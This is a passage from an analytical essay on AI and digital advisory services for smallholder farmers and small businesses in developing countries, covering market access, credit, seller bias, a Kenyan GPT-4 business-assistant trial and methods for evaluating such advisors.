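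In 2008, the researchers gave farmers in 48 of 72 randomly chosen villages the previous day's wholesale price every day for 11 months. In half of these villages, they phoned four households per village. In the other half, a shopkeeper posted the prices in three public places. Farmers checked prices more often, and their estimates became about 14% more accurate. On average, neither the amount they sold nor the price they received changed, but the price they received followed the wholesale price more closely.

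Mitra and colleagues explain this with a bargaining model. A farmer who refuses the village trader's offer can take her potatoes to a small local market about 5 km away, where other traders pay more on days when the wholesale price is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those traders would pay her 3 rupees after transport costs on high-price days and 2 on low-price days, and that the two are equally common. If she can't tell which kind of day it is, the village trader can offer 2.5 every day and she will accept. If she knows the wholesale price, he has to offer 3 on high-price days but can offer 2 on low-price days, so the average is still 2.5.

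A chatbot that quoted the same prices in fluent Bengali would not have raised her average price, because she would still have had nowhere better to sell. Mitra and colleagues point out that price information did raise average prices in a part of India where farmers sell directly to wholesale buyers.

### Adding a second buyer

Vota (2026) concludes in *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?* that digital services raise incomes when they bring in another buyer. He notes that in one count of farmer registrations in Africa, 68% were with advisory services and 8% were with services linking farmers to markets.

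The Unified Market Platform in the Indian state of Karnataka let outside traders bid in every state market. Retsef Levi and colleagues found that it raised paddy prices by 5%. They calculated that this raised smallholders' profits by 36 to 159%, because their margins are thin. One member of the team worked for the platform's operator. Prices for cotton, green gram and pigeon pea didn't change, partly because the few traders who dominated those crops continued to do so online.

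The evidence from fishing in Kerala is similar. Robert Jensen found that once fishermen had a mobile signal, 30 to 40% of them took their catch to other markets, and profits rose by 8%. Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell later found that this held in the north of the state but generally not in the south, where fishermen's debts tied them to one landing place.

Vota suggests that funders ask how many buyers a farmer can sell to before and after a project. In West Bengal, that count would have been misleading. The average village had about ten traders, but 43 to 51% of traders admitted that they shared information about recent offers before making their own. It would be better to ask farmers whether anyone who doesn't deal with their usual trader would make them an offer. Vota also somewhat understates the value of advice. The 2025 meta-analysis he cites, by Robert Beach and colleagues, found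 that digital information raised farm incomes by 6% on average (95% range 2 to 9%), although half of its ten income studies found no significant change.

Market information can also raise farmers' profits when they get it early enough to change what they grow. In West Bengal, farmers began receiving the daily prices in January, after they had planted. *Market Intelligence, Entrepreneurial Behavior, and Profitability in Agriculture* (Takeshima, Maruyama and Yamauchi, 2026) evaluates a programme in northern Uganda that took representatives of farmer groups to markets to ask traders about prices, quality and seasonal demand before the groups chose their crops. The groups also received training and some equipment, such as small irrigation systems.

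Compared with the control groups, revenue rose by 20 to 25% and the prices farmers received rose by about 20%. Farmers also got to know more buyers. The researchers attribute a meaningful share of the gains to better market information, but that estimate assumes nothing else made some farmers both better informed and more successful. The trial used no digital service, and its 40 surveyed groups are a small sample. An AI advisor could still copy the idea by asking who will buy a crop, and at what price, before recommending it.

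Buyers may affect how farmers grow a crop as well as what they earn from it. In a survey of 1,673 Nigerian tomato farmers, those who sold to wholesalers and aggregators followed more of the recommended practices (Okafor, 2026, *Informal buyers linked to wider use of safer growing and handling practices*). Larger-scale farmers with modern irrigation were also more likely to have such buyers, so the buyers may not be the cause.

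Some platforms now combine these roles. Winich, in Nigeria, lets small processors order produce by app, pay for it and have it delivered. *How Winich’s market aggregation platform is driving financial inclusion*, published by GSMA, a mobile industry body that supported the company, credits the platform with more than $30 million of trade in 2024. The report has no control group, so it can't show how much of that produce farmers would have sold anyway, or at what price.

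### Crop2Cash in Nigeria

Crop2Cash, a Nigerian company, sells farmers inputs on credit and also advises them. According to GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025), Crop2Cash sent each farmer 50 to 70 advisory texts on average during its grant, and in July 2024 it launched an AI phone hotline in Yoruba, Hausa and English. Farmers don't need a smartphone to use the hotline.

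IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026), an article featuring Crop2Cash, reports that farmers value digital advice more for helping them sell than for helping them grow, contrary to common assumptions. The company's loan records and surveys suggest one possible reason. *Credit Access, Demand, and Repayment among Smallholder Farmers in Nigeria* (Ambler, Balana and colleagues, 2025) compares Crop2Cash borrowers, who mostly grew maize, with neighbours who more often grew tomatoes, peppers and other cash crops. The neighbours sold about 3.3 million naira of crops and the borrowers about 1.2 million, though the neighbours' farms were only slightly larger. The neighbours also spent more on inputs and may differ in other ways, but the gap is far larger than what a better fertilizer dose would probably add to a maize harvest.

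The things farmers value don't always raise their income. The West Bengal farmers also followed prices more closely when they could, but on average they earned no more.

In the season that Ambler and colleagues studied, a dry season that began in December 2023, 286 farmers each received 200,000 naira of inputs on credit and owed another 30,000 in interest and fees. The researchers randomly offered some of them an extra 10% in cash or in inputs. More than a year after repayments began, only 38% of the farmers had repaid in full and 27% had paid nothing, though Crop2Cash had told the researchers that 80 to 90% of borrowers usually repaid on time.

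The extra loans didn't change repayment, so slightly larger loans didn't cause the nonpayment. The farmers who paid nothing had smaller farms and reported crop sales of about 720,000 naira, compared with 1.3 million for those who repaid in full. The debt of 230,000 naira was therefore about 32% of sales for farmers who paid nothing and 17% for those who repaid in full. These averages are uncertain because the researchers could not find a third of the farmers who had paid nothing. Before offering a loan, an advisor could easily ask a farmer how much she expects to sell. The trial can't show whether the loans made anyone richer, because every farmer in it had one.

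Most of the repayments came in just after harvests, which supports setting due dates by the crop calendar. J-PAL similarly concludes that ordinary microcredit suits farmers poorly because repayments start too soon. Its review found that credit alone rarely raises farm profits, but that well-designed bundles of inputs with information, insurance or market access do.

A lender can also collect repayment from the crop. Babban Gona, a Nigerian social enterprise described by 60 Decibels, supplies inputs on credit, and farmers repay through crop sales at the end of the season. This makes default harder, but it can prevent the farmer from selling to another buyer, as debts did for the fishermen in south Kerala. The loan contract should therefore let her sell to anyone and repay in cash. In West Bengal, farmers who owed money to a trader said they were free to do this.

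### A Kenyan trial of advice with coordination

A pilot in Kenya tests whether an AI advisor can coordinate supply and sales as well as give advice. It works through agripreneurs, local agents who deliver inputs, advise farmers and help them reach markets. According to J-PAL, the pilot's WhatsApp chatbot answers farmers' questions about crops, inputs, pests and weather, and sends the agents notifications and summaries of those questions so they can decide what to stock and whom to visit.

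The researchers randomly assign agents, along with the farmers they serve, to one of two groups. One gets the chatbot with both functions and the other carries on as before. The pilot runs from February 2026 to January 2027 and has no results yet. It can't separate the effect of advice from that of coordination, so the full trial will add a third group whose chatbot only gives advice. Comparing the two chatbot groups will test whether adding coordination helps farmers more than advice alone.

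The study's design will affect how far the results apply elsewhere. All the groups already have an agent who brings inputs and market access, so even the advice-only farmers will have more means to act than most chatbot users. Agents with the chatbot may also win customers from those without it, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is. The researchers could check for this by tracking total sales in each area, including sales by agents in the control group.

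IFPRI's *Private sector led digital agricultural extension for smallholder farmers* describes another comparison of individual and combined services, with Crop2Cash and platforms in Pakistan and Nepal as cases.

### When the higher cost pays off

Suppose a practice is worth $50 a season, after costs, to each farmer who adopts it. Advice costs $2 per farmer, and a paired service that also arranges credit and delivery costs $10. Each row below covers 1,000 farmers. The number of extra adopters from advice is based on the odds ratio of 1.22 from the text-message trials, and all the other figures are invented.

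| Share who would act anyway | Service | Running cost | Extra adopters | Gain to farmers | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, because few can pay | Advice | $2,000 | 19 | $950 | −$1,050 |
| 10%, because few can pay | Paired service | $10,000 | 300 | $15,000 | +$5,000 |
| 40%, and most can pay | Advice | $2,000 | 49 | $2,450 | +$450 |
| 40%, and most can pay | Paired service | $10,000 | 80 | $4,000 | −$6,000 |

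The paired service costs $8 more per farmer, so it beats advice alone only if it gets at least 16 more farmers in 100 to adopt (8 / 50). A gain of that size is plausible where money is the obstacle. In Tanzania, 67 more farmers in 100 used fertilizer when they got a voucher with the advice than when they got advice alone. But they stopped using it when the vouchers ended, so a team should budget for the cost every season.

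Loan losses would raise the funder's costs. Borrowers in the Nigerian control group had repaid an average of about 121,000 naira on loans of 200,000, so the lender had lost 39% of what it lent. If the 300 adopters in the example borrowed $60 each and repaid at the same rate, the service would cost its funder about $17,000 instead of $10,000. The total gain wouldn't change, because the farmers would keep the extra $7,000. To cover such losses from interest alone, the lender would have to charge about 89% instead of 15%, even if the higher rate caused no additional defaults.

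The value of a second buyer depends on how much a farmer sells. A 5% price increase, like the one for paddy in Karnataka, is worth $20 to a farmer who sells $400 of crops and $2 to one who sells $40. If connecting each farmer costs $10, the connection is worthwhile only for those who sell at least $200, which leaves out many of the poorest. For them, a benefit payment or a cheaper input may be worth more.

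### Who pays for the advisor

Farmers are unlikely to cover these costs. *Try before you buy*, a Nigerian trial, found that farmers would pay about $1 to $2 a year for tailored advice. Those who had received it free for two years would pay 19 to 85% more, especially for advice on soil fertility and market information, but still not enough to cover the cost of delivery. Grow Asia, which supports farming partnerships in Southeast Asia, says that signing up a paying farmer typically costs more than the farmer will ever pay. It names the sale of farmers' data as the other source of income. Input sellers and lenders can also recover the cost of an advisor from the sales and loans it brings in.

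Such an advisor can check what is in stock and turn a recommendation into an order, but its owner earns money from only some of its recommendations.

In the earlier spraying example, the advisor had to be more than 60% sure before recommending the spray. If it recommends spraying when it is only 30% sure, the farmer loses 75 on average (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 150), while a seller who earns 20 on each bottle earns it whether or not the spray was needed. A team can unintentionally build a chatbot that gives this kind of advice by comparing two versions and keeping the one that brings in more orders.

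Payments to agents create the same problem. One Acre Fund's bonus to field officers got more farmers to buy lime, which is good on acid soil, but it also gives officers a reason to sell lime to farmers who don't need it. Africa Sustainability Matters reports that about 81% of the village advisers in a Nigerian scheme now earn commissions from advisory services, and presents this as a way to keep the scheme going. In the Kenyan pilot, the agents both advise farmers and deliver their inputs, and one partner is the local arm of OCP, a Moroccan fertilizer producer. That doesn't show that the advice is biased, but the trial should record whether farmers with the chatbot buy more fertilizer than independent agronomists would recommend.

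### Safeguards against a seller's bias

The most useful safeguard is to keep commissions and profit margins out of the system that chooses the recommendation. That system should compare all feasible actions at market prices, including hand-picking and doing nothing, and only then look up who sells the chosen product. The advisor should show the farmer the price at more than one shop where possible, and tell her if its owner earns money from the sale. Disclosure alone isn't enough, because a farmer with one shop in reach can't do much with the information.

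The team can pay agents a fixed amount for each farmer they serve. An equal commission on every product would stop agents from favouring one brand, but they would still earn more from a farmer who buys something than from one who needs nothing.

The operator also has to decide who bears the loss from bad advice and who may use the farmer's answers. Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Enabling smallholder adoption of agricultural AI in sub-Saharan Africa* raises the questions, for Nigeria and Rwanda, of whether the company, the extension agent or the farmer is responsible when wrong planting advice destroys a crop, and who can profit from the data she shares. An operator can answer both in its terms of service, for example by promising to cancel the debt on any input it recommended by mistake and not to pass what she says about her cash to a lender unless she applies for a loan.

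An outside reviewer can check whether these rules work by removing the seller's name from 200 real questions and asking independent agronomists in which cases the farmer should buy something. If the agronomists recommend buying in 40% of cases and the advisor does so in 60%, the gap is too large to be chance. The reviewer can then run the same questions through a copy of the advisor with the seller's products removed from its catalogue. If the copy recommends hand-picking to farmers whom the original told to spray, even though other shops nearby sell an equivalent spray at the same price, the original's advice depends on what the seller stocks.

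## Users who end up worse off

Even an advisor with nothing to sell can leave its users poorer. The hybrid-seed example showed how following only part of a plan can cost a farmer money, and a model judge rated ordinary chatbot answers as less safe for vulnerable people. Unlike these, a trial with small businesses in Kenya measured income.

### An assistant for 640 small businesses

For the 2023 trial in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited business owners through a Facebook advertisement that didn't mention AI. Most of them sold food or clothes, or farmed. Their average age was 26, two-thirds were men, and 90% had at least started college. Their average monthly profit was about 19,600 shillings, or $120.

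The researchers randomly gave 322 owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to International Labour Organization business guides, which almost nobody used. The assistant's instructions described its users as Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and told it to avoid costly solutions. It had to answer each question with three to five strategies, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one.

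The owners filled in surveys about their sales and profits over the past week and month, three times before the researchers introduced the assistant and four times in the two months or so afterwards. The researchers combined the answers into one index and compared owners whose businesses had started below the median with those above it, a split they had registered in advance. The table gives the published results, with more detailed estimates from a 2024 version of the paper by Otis and colleagues.

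| Group | Published effect | p-value, adjusted for several tests | 2024 estimate and 95% range (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | None detectable | 0.32 | +0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) |
| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| Stronger half | Over 15% better | 0.09 | +0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) |
| Gap between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.02 | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48) |

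The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the range of estimates for the gain includes zero. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that the assistant was harmless.

### The advice owners carried out

Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in what owners asked, what the assistant replied and what owners later said they had changed. The two halves asked much the same things. About 90% of the weaker owners and 86% of the stronger ones asked at least one question, and they sent an average of 19 and 16 messages, respectively. The researchers trained one model to guess which half an owner belonged to from the owner's messages, and another to guess it from the assistant's replies. Neither did better than always guessing the larger group. The median owner in each half received 15 suggestions.

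Owners in both halves also acted on the assistant's replies. A word in those replies was about 3 percentage points more likely to appear in the owner's account of changes to the business, after controlling for the words in the owner's questions.

Weaker and stronger owners described different changes. Among weaker owners, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that by 12 points. It had no clear effect on how often stronger owners mentioned them. Stronger owners with the assistant used about 20% more uncommon words to describe their changes, which suggests more specific ideas. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes one owner who began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe and a car-wash owner who sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

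The appendix includes a conversation with a milk seller from the weaker half. His supplier had raised prices, he had raised his own, and customers were leaving. The assistant's suggestions included a free litre with every ten and occasional "buy one get one free" offers. The conversation doesn't give his prices, but suppose he buys milk at 55 shillings a litre and sells it at 65. He normally makes 100 shillings on ten litres. If he gives away an extra litre, he makes 650 − 11 × 55 = 45, so he needs more than twice as many bulk buyers to make the same profit. If he sells two litres for the price of one, he loses 45 shillings on each pair, and extra customers add to the loss.

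He then asked what else he could sell, and the assistant suggested other dairy products. He came back and said he couldn't find a reliable supplier and customers didn't like the new products. Later he wrote that yogurt hadn't worked. The assistant replied with five more ideas, starting with cheese-making, without asking how much he had lost or why the yogurt had failed.

The other conversation is with a stronger owner, who ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus. He objected that a more distinctive menu would raise his prices beyond what his customers could pay, and the assistant suggested cheaper versions, such as paper loyalty cards and dishes made from local ingredients. He tried one special meal, got fair returns, and asked whether to change the whole menu. The assistant told him to add new dishes one at a time.

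The stall owner got better advice partly because he volunteered what his customers could afford and rejected suggestions that didn't fit. The assistant had instructions to learn about the business before answering, but in these two conversations it asked for details only once, and it gave its list of tips in the same message. Neither conversation shows what happened to profits, so they illustrate the researchers' explanation but don't test it.

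### Whether poor judgement explains the losses

Otis and colleagues conclude that weaker owners were less able to pick good advice out of a mixed list, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the losses. Stronger owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising 55% of the time, slightly more than weaker owners did with the assistant, so these can't be bad moves for every business. The size of the effect is also a problem. If the only weaker owners harmed were the extra 12 in 100 who turned to discounts or advertising, each would have had to lose about 80% of their income to pull the group's average down by nearly 10%. Some owners who would have discounted anyway may have cut prices further, and others may have lost money on new products, as the milk seller did, but the word counts can't show either.

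In a February 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks, but they dropped this explanation from later versions. None of the seven possible mechanisms they had planned to measure by survey, such as management practices and time use, showed a consistent effect.

A lack of money could produce the same pattern as a lack of judgement. An owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out, while a discount needs no cash up front. A poorer owner given the same five suggestions may see that she can't afford the good one and choose one she can start that afternoon. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* adds that firms in emerging markets often have less to fall back on after a mistake. A trial could separate the two explanations by giving a random half of the assistant's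 users a small grant. If the weaker owners then chose more specific changes and stopped losing money, a lack of cash was the obstacle.

The evidence for the losses themselves is stronger, though not conclusive. Otis and colleagues had registered only three ways to split the sample, which limited their room to keep dividing it until some group showed a loss. The other two splits, by gender and earlier use of ChatGPT, showed nothing clear. They also used an algorithm to rank owners by how much the assistant was predicted to help them. The lower-ranked half lost 0.27 standard deviations and the other half gained 0.35, and businesses that had started out strong were much more common in the half that gained. The results are weakest on a log-like scale, which the researchers had also registered but distrust because it exaggerates the importance of zero sales.

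A bigger concern is that owners reported their own sales and profits, and an assistant that recommends better record-keeping could change what they report. Two months is also a short time to measure results. Advertising costs money immediately but may bring customers later, so some of the measured loss could be investment that hadn't yet paid off.

A newer model would probably fix only part of the problem. Newer models are better than GPT-4 at using facts that users give them, but the milk seller never mentioned his margin, and a newer model with the same instructions would still have to produce three to five strategies for every question. The trial is best read as a test of a design in which an advisor that knew little about the business offered a long list of plausible ideas.

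Trials now under way could settle more of this. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is a registered study that will measure entrepreneurs' practices, sales and profits in several rounds of surveys. Its intervention was due to end in mid-November 2026, and it has no results yet. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* will measure similar outcomes. Where AI does a task instead of giving advice, small firms seem to do at least as well as large ones. In experiments on an online retail platform, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found mostly insignificant differences between smaller and larger sellers, with estimates that often favoured the smaller ones.

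### People the advisor never reaches

A woman without a phone can end up worse off if a ministry pays for a chatbot by cutting the visits she relied on, even though the chatbot itself can't mislead her.

GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that 810 million women and 595 million men in low- and middle-income countries do not use mobile internet. The industry body names cost, skills and safety as the main barriers. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* puts usage at 74% of men and 65% of women. The gap is widest in sub-Saharan Africa, where women are 26% less likely than men to use mobile internet, and South Asia, where they are 25% less likely. Most of the trials of farm advice took place in these two regions. CIO Africa's *810m Women Still Not Using Mobile Internet* adds that the gap is two to three times wider in rural areas than in cities.

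A service that works on any phone narrows the gender gap in access but does not close it. Women are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to TechTrendsKE's *810 Million Women Still Offline as Mobile Gender Gap Persists, GSMA Warns* (2026), and 7% less likely to own any mobile phone, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026). Women are also 20% less likely to use generative AI, according to an analysis of 18 studies with more than 140,000 people, reported in Jackson's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* (2025). *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), from the same research, found that this gap remains when women and men have equal access.

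People who read little are shut out of text chat for a different reason. The Kenyan trial can't show how they would fare, since nine in ten of the business owners in it had been to college, but a Tanzanian pilot may. It gives small business owners voice training and a voice chatbot that could work in local languages. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) puts the sample at 1,200, and the pilot's registry entry, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026), gives an end date of December 2026.

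Voice lines cost more to run than text, and speech systems still misunderstand some languages, so serving people who rely on voice means spending more per person for answers that are, for now, a little worse. It is cheaper to let a women's group or an extension agent ask questions on users' behalf, but those users give up some privacy.

### When everyone follows the same advice

Advice can also hurt people who never used the advisor, by changing prices. Suppose 1,000 farmers in a district each sell 10 bags of onions at 100 shillings a bag, and an advisor shows its users how to grow 14. Suppose also that the price falls by 10 shillings for every extra 1,000 bags that reach the local market.

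| Farmers who follow the advice | Price per bag | Each user's sales | Each non-user's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 1,000 |
| 1 | about 100 | about 1,400 | about 1,000 |
| 500 | 80 | 1,120 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 840 | – |

The first farmer to follow the advice gains 400 shillings. When half the district follows it, users gain 120 and everyone else loses 200. When all of them follow it, every farmer grows more onions and earns less than before. People who buy onions gain throughout. A trial comparing users with non-users in the same market would overstate the value of the advice at the halfway point as 320 shillings, because it would add the non-users' loss to the users' gain.

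The economists Jakob Svensson and David Yanagizawa-Drott found this pattern in Uganda, where radio stations broadcast city crop prices to farmers. Farmers within reach of the broadcasts sold and earned more. But so many of them responded that city prices fell, and farmers without the broadcasts earned less. Total crop revenue across both groups didn't rise.

Shops compete in the same way. If one milk seller's discount draws customers from another, the second may cut his price too, leaving both with the same customers as before and thinner margins. This effect would barely have shown up in the Kenyan trial, because its 640 businesses were scattered across a country of more than 50 million people. Otis and colleagues say their results may not hold once many firms use AI, since firms could adopt the same practices and compete harder on price, or good practices could spread and help everyone.

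How much extra output lowers a crop's price depends on the market. Extra maize from one district barely changes a national price, while extra tomatoes can oversupply a town's market. For perishable crops sold locally, the advisor should estimate returns at the price it expects after its users have followed the advice, and stop recommending a crop once enough of them have chosen it. Later users then get a second-best crop, and the operator has to decide who gets the best one. Advice that saves money without raising output, such as skipping an unnecessary spray, doesn't lower the price of anyone else's crop.

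### Safeguards and what they cost

The Kenyan assistant would have been safer if it had first asked about the business and then offered one or two options, ranked by what the owner would gain on average and what she could lose. Every extra suggestion is another chance to pick a bad one. But a short list may leave out an unusual idea that a capable owner would have used, and the Mexican farmers who chose their own inputs kept up new practices for longer. The advisor could give a short list by default and more ideas to anyone who asks.

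Before suggesting a price cut, the advisor should check the margin. Let m be the owner's profit on an item as a share of its price, and d the proposed cut, also as a share. Profit per item falls from m to m − d, so to break even, the number of items sold has to rise by

d / (m − d).

With a margin of 50%, a 10% price cut pays for itself if sales rise by a quarter. With a margin of 20%, sales have to double, and with a margin of 10% or less, no increase is enough. Similarly, with a margin of 20%, an advert that costs 1,000 shillings has to bring in 5,000 shillings of extra sales to pay for itself.

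This requires asking what the owner pays for the item and what she sells it for. Most owners in the Kenyan trial could probably have answered, since they reported following an average of 13 of 16 good business practices, a list that includes working out the cost of their main products. Poorer traders may need help working out their costs. The check also needs an exception for goods about to spoil, because selling milk at almost any price is better than letting it go sour.

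Existing services don't always make this check visible. MAIA's *AI business coaching*, the website of a WhatsApp coach for small firms in Latin America, shows an example in which the coach proposes two meals for the price of one on slow afternoons. The exchange doesn't mention the cost of the food, and if that is more than half the price of a meal, the offer loses money on every sale. The rest of the design is closer to what the Kenyan results suggest. MAIA keeps a profile of each business, proposes one move a week and asks within 24 hours how it went. In a survey of 102 Colombian coffee farmers, 55% said they had carried out its recommendations, but the survey had no control group, so it doesn't show whether they were better off.

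Follow-up messages are easy to send, but they catch only the problems owners notice. One of the weaker Kenyan owners wrote that free delivery was "really working out", but it may have increased orders without increasing profit, so the advisor should ask about costs as well as sales. It should also agree on a stopping rule with the owner before the change begins. Suppose the milk seller sells 50 litres a day at a margin of 10 shillings and wants to cut his price by 3. He needs to sell 72 litres a day to earn as much as before, so the advisor could tell him, "Try it for two weeks. If you aren't selling 72 litres a day by then, go back to the old price."

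Sales vary from week to week, so a rule like this will sometimes end a change that was working. Going back may also lose this seller customers, as happened the last time he raised his price. The advisor should therefore first suggest changes that are easy to undo, such as selling half-litres.

Someone else can also carry part of the risk. *Raising Retail Productivity through Data Pooling*, a registered trial with 1,000 shops in Lusaka, Zambia, recommends new products to some shopkeepers and offers to buy back unsold stock from half of them. That offer would have spared the milk seller his loss on yogurt. The provider pays for every bad recommendation, which gives it a reason to make fewer, but shopkeepers may order carelessly if returns are free.

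The operator needs to write its own stopping rule before launch. A reasonable one is to withdraw open-ended advice from any group whose estimated effect has a 95% range entirely below zero. The weaker half of the Kenyan sample would have met that condition. The rule would deny the service to people who want it and are mostly poorer than those who keep it, so the operator should have something else to offer them.

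Owners who end up worse off with the assistant could instead get help from a person or from an AI tool that finishes a narrow task, such as writing a product description. In *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI business-planning tool in a small business centre, other entrepreneurs helped users tell accurate output from text that only sounded plausible. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence for adding human coaches. The main cost is the coaches' time. The assistant costs a few dollars per owner, while most training programmes cost hundreds. *The Impact of Publicly Funded Small Business Advisory Services* (2026) estimates that in the United States, each extra hour of consulting a year raises a firm's revenue by 3.6 to 5.2%. If an hour did half as much for a Kenyan shop with $250 of monthly sales,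 it would bring in about $55 to $80 a year in revenue, and much less in profit. A coach would therefore have to be cheap or work only with the owners the assistant is most likely to harm.

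## Measuring whether an AI advisor works

In the Kenyan business trial, a team that measured only use and adoption would have counted the weaker owners as successes, because their losses showed up only in sales and profits.

An advisor can fail at any step between the question and the result, so a team needs a measure for each step. Any measure can look good while something it doesn't cover goes wrong.

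| Step | What to measure | What the measure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | How many of the facts in an expert's answer the advisor gives, and how many it contradicts | Whether the user can afford or obtain what it recommends |
| Take-up | Share of people offered the service who use it, and who come back | Whether they did anything, since people also come back when the first answer was no help |
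| Understanding | Whether users can repeat the product, dose and date in their own words | Whether they believe the advice |
| Feasibility | Share of recommendations that users could have carried out in time | Whether the actions were worth doing |
| Compliance and adoption | Receipts, sales records, visits to fields | What users would have done anyway |
| Outcomes | Weighed harvests, income, food consumption | Losses among some users when the average is good |
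| Losses | Debts taken on, animals sold, money spent on inputs that didn't pay | Harm to people who never used the service |

### Testing the model, the system and its use

In *Beyond the model*, an article published by the agricultural research network CGIAR, Kpodo (2026) argues that evaluators of farm advisors should assess the model, the system and the process, because accuracy scores measure only part of what makes advice succeed. To test the model, a team types in questions and checks the replies. To test the system, it plays a recording of a farmer's question over a poor phone line and checks the spoken answer, which also reveals errors in speech recognition and translation. The pilot that mistook "mushroom" for "mosquitoes" would have passed the first test but failed the second. To assess the process, the team looks at who uses the system, who helps them, and what they do with the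 answers. Only this assessment would reveal that farmers can't afford a spray the system recommends.

Development organisations use a similar scheme. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, proposes four levels, which test whether the model behaves as intended, whether people use the product, whether it changes what they think, feel and do, and whether their lives improve. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which draws on 30 experts, sets a minimum for each level. The model level requires 30 to 50 realistic questions with ideal answers, expert review and a safety threshold. The second level requires counts of people who use the product once and people who return. The user level requires one measure of behaviour, a short survey, an outside check and an early warning of harm. The outcome level requires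 a comparison group large enough to show an effect, one frozen version of the product or a few known ones, and data on costs.

These minimums are low. If an advisor gives no dangerous answers to 50 test questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 6%. The minimums also don't include a check on whether users had the means to act, which a team could add at the third level.

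### High scores for advice and for satisfaction

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green tests FarmerChat's answers. The team breaks an expert's answer into single facts, such as a dose or a date. Recall is the share of those facts that appear in the model's answer, and precision is the share of the model's facts that appear in the expert's. Extra training on expert-checked facts raised recall for GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 26% to 50%, but lowered precision from 64% to 53%. Llama 3 8B had a precision of 94% because it said very little, but its recall was only 13%. Reporting only one of the two measures can therefore be misleading.

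One expert fact in the test is that farmers should apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. A model that repeats this gets full credit even if the farmer can afford only 10 kg. The test also rates practical feasibility, but the model that assigns the rating isn't told the farmer's budget. Singh and colleagues call for field trials to find out whether better scores lead to better harvests.

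Usage figures can reveal obstacles to using an advisor. According to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, co-written by Digital Green's chief executive, 21% more people completed sign-up after Digital Green's FarmerChat dropped its long registration form. In one partnership with a phone company, free data coincided with a 31% increase in queries. Longer sessions are harder to interpret, because people may spend more time in an app when it confuses them.

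60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 Kenyan users by phone. Two-thirds rated their willingness to recommend the app at 9 or 10 out of 10, and 96% said their farming had improved. But the survey included only people who had used the app, half of whom had a university, polytechnic or higher qualification, and it had no comparison group. About seven in ten said they had applied the app's advice in the past 30 days. Digital Green reasonably took that figure as encouragement to pay for randomized trials.

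### The feasible share

60 Decibels also ran a more informative test, using each user's most recent questions and the replies from the app's records. Interviewers, who saw only the questions, asked farmers what they had done afterwards, and analysts compared these accounts with the app's advice. About two-thirds of the farmers had taken some action, and 49% of the actions matched the advice at least partly. If the 49% refers only to farmers who acted, about a third of all respondents did something close to what the app recommended, and some of them would have done it anyway.

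A team can adapt this method to measure the feasible share, which is the proportion of recommendations that users could have carried out with what they had by the time the action was due. It would collect the data as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recommendations from the records, including those to people who never came back. For each, write down the cash, labour, products and permission it required, and the last useful date.
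2. Phone the user within a week of that date. Without seeing the recommendation, the interviewer asks how much the user could have spent by then, who could have done the work, and whether anyone else had to agree.
3. Check whether the nearest shop had the product that week, and at what price.
4. Have someone else compare the requirements with the answers. The recommendation counts as feasible only if the user could have met all of them together, without selling an animal or going to a moneylender. If the advisor offered several options, one feasible option is enough.
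5. At the end of the call, ask what the user did and why.

The interviewer shouldn't just ask whether the user could have followed the advice, because people may blame a lack of money when the real reason was something else.

Suppose the team draws 200 recommendations, reaches 150 of the users, and classifies 90 of those 150 recommendations (60%) as feasible. If none of the 50 missing users could have acted, the share for the whole sample is 45%, and if all of them could, it is 70%. People who don't answer the phone may well be poorer, so the team should report this range as well as the 60%.

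The last question shows what to fix:

| Recommendation | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 50 | 40 |
| Not feasible | 5 | 55 |

Of the 150 users, 55 (37%) followed the advice. Another 55 didn't follow it because they couldn't, and they need a different recommendation or some means of following this one. The remaining 40 could have followed it but didn't. They may have misunderstood, doubted or forgotten it, or had a good reason to ignore it. Five of the users who followed the advice apparently couldn't afford to. They are worth calling again, because either the interview missed some of their money or they went into debt.

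A team could push the feasible share close to 100% by recommending only trivial actions. In the armyworm example, advice to spray the worst rows was feasible for 60% of farmers and produced an average gain of 1,080 shillings across all farmers. If 95% of farmers could pick larvae off the worst rows for a gain of 500, the average would be 475. So the team should compare versions of an advisor by multiplying the feasible share by the expected gain.

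Such a comparison can be small. If the team randomly assigns users to an advisor that asks about cash or one that doesn't, about 150 completed interviews per version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the feasible share from 60% to 75%.

### Counting losses

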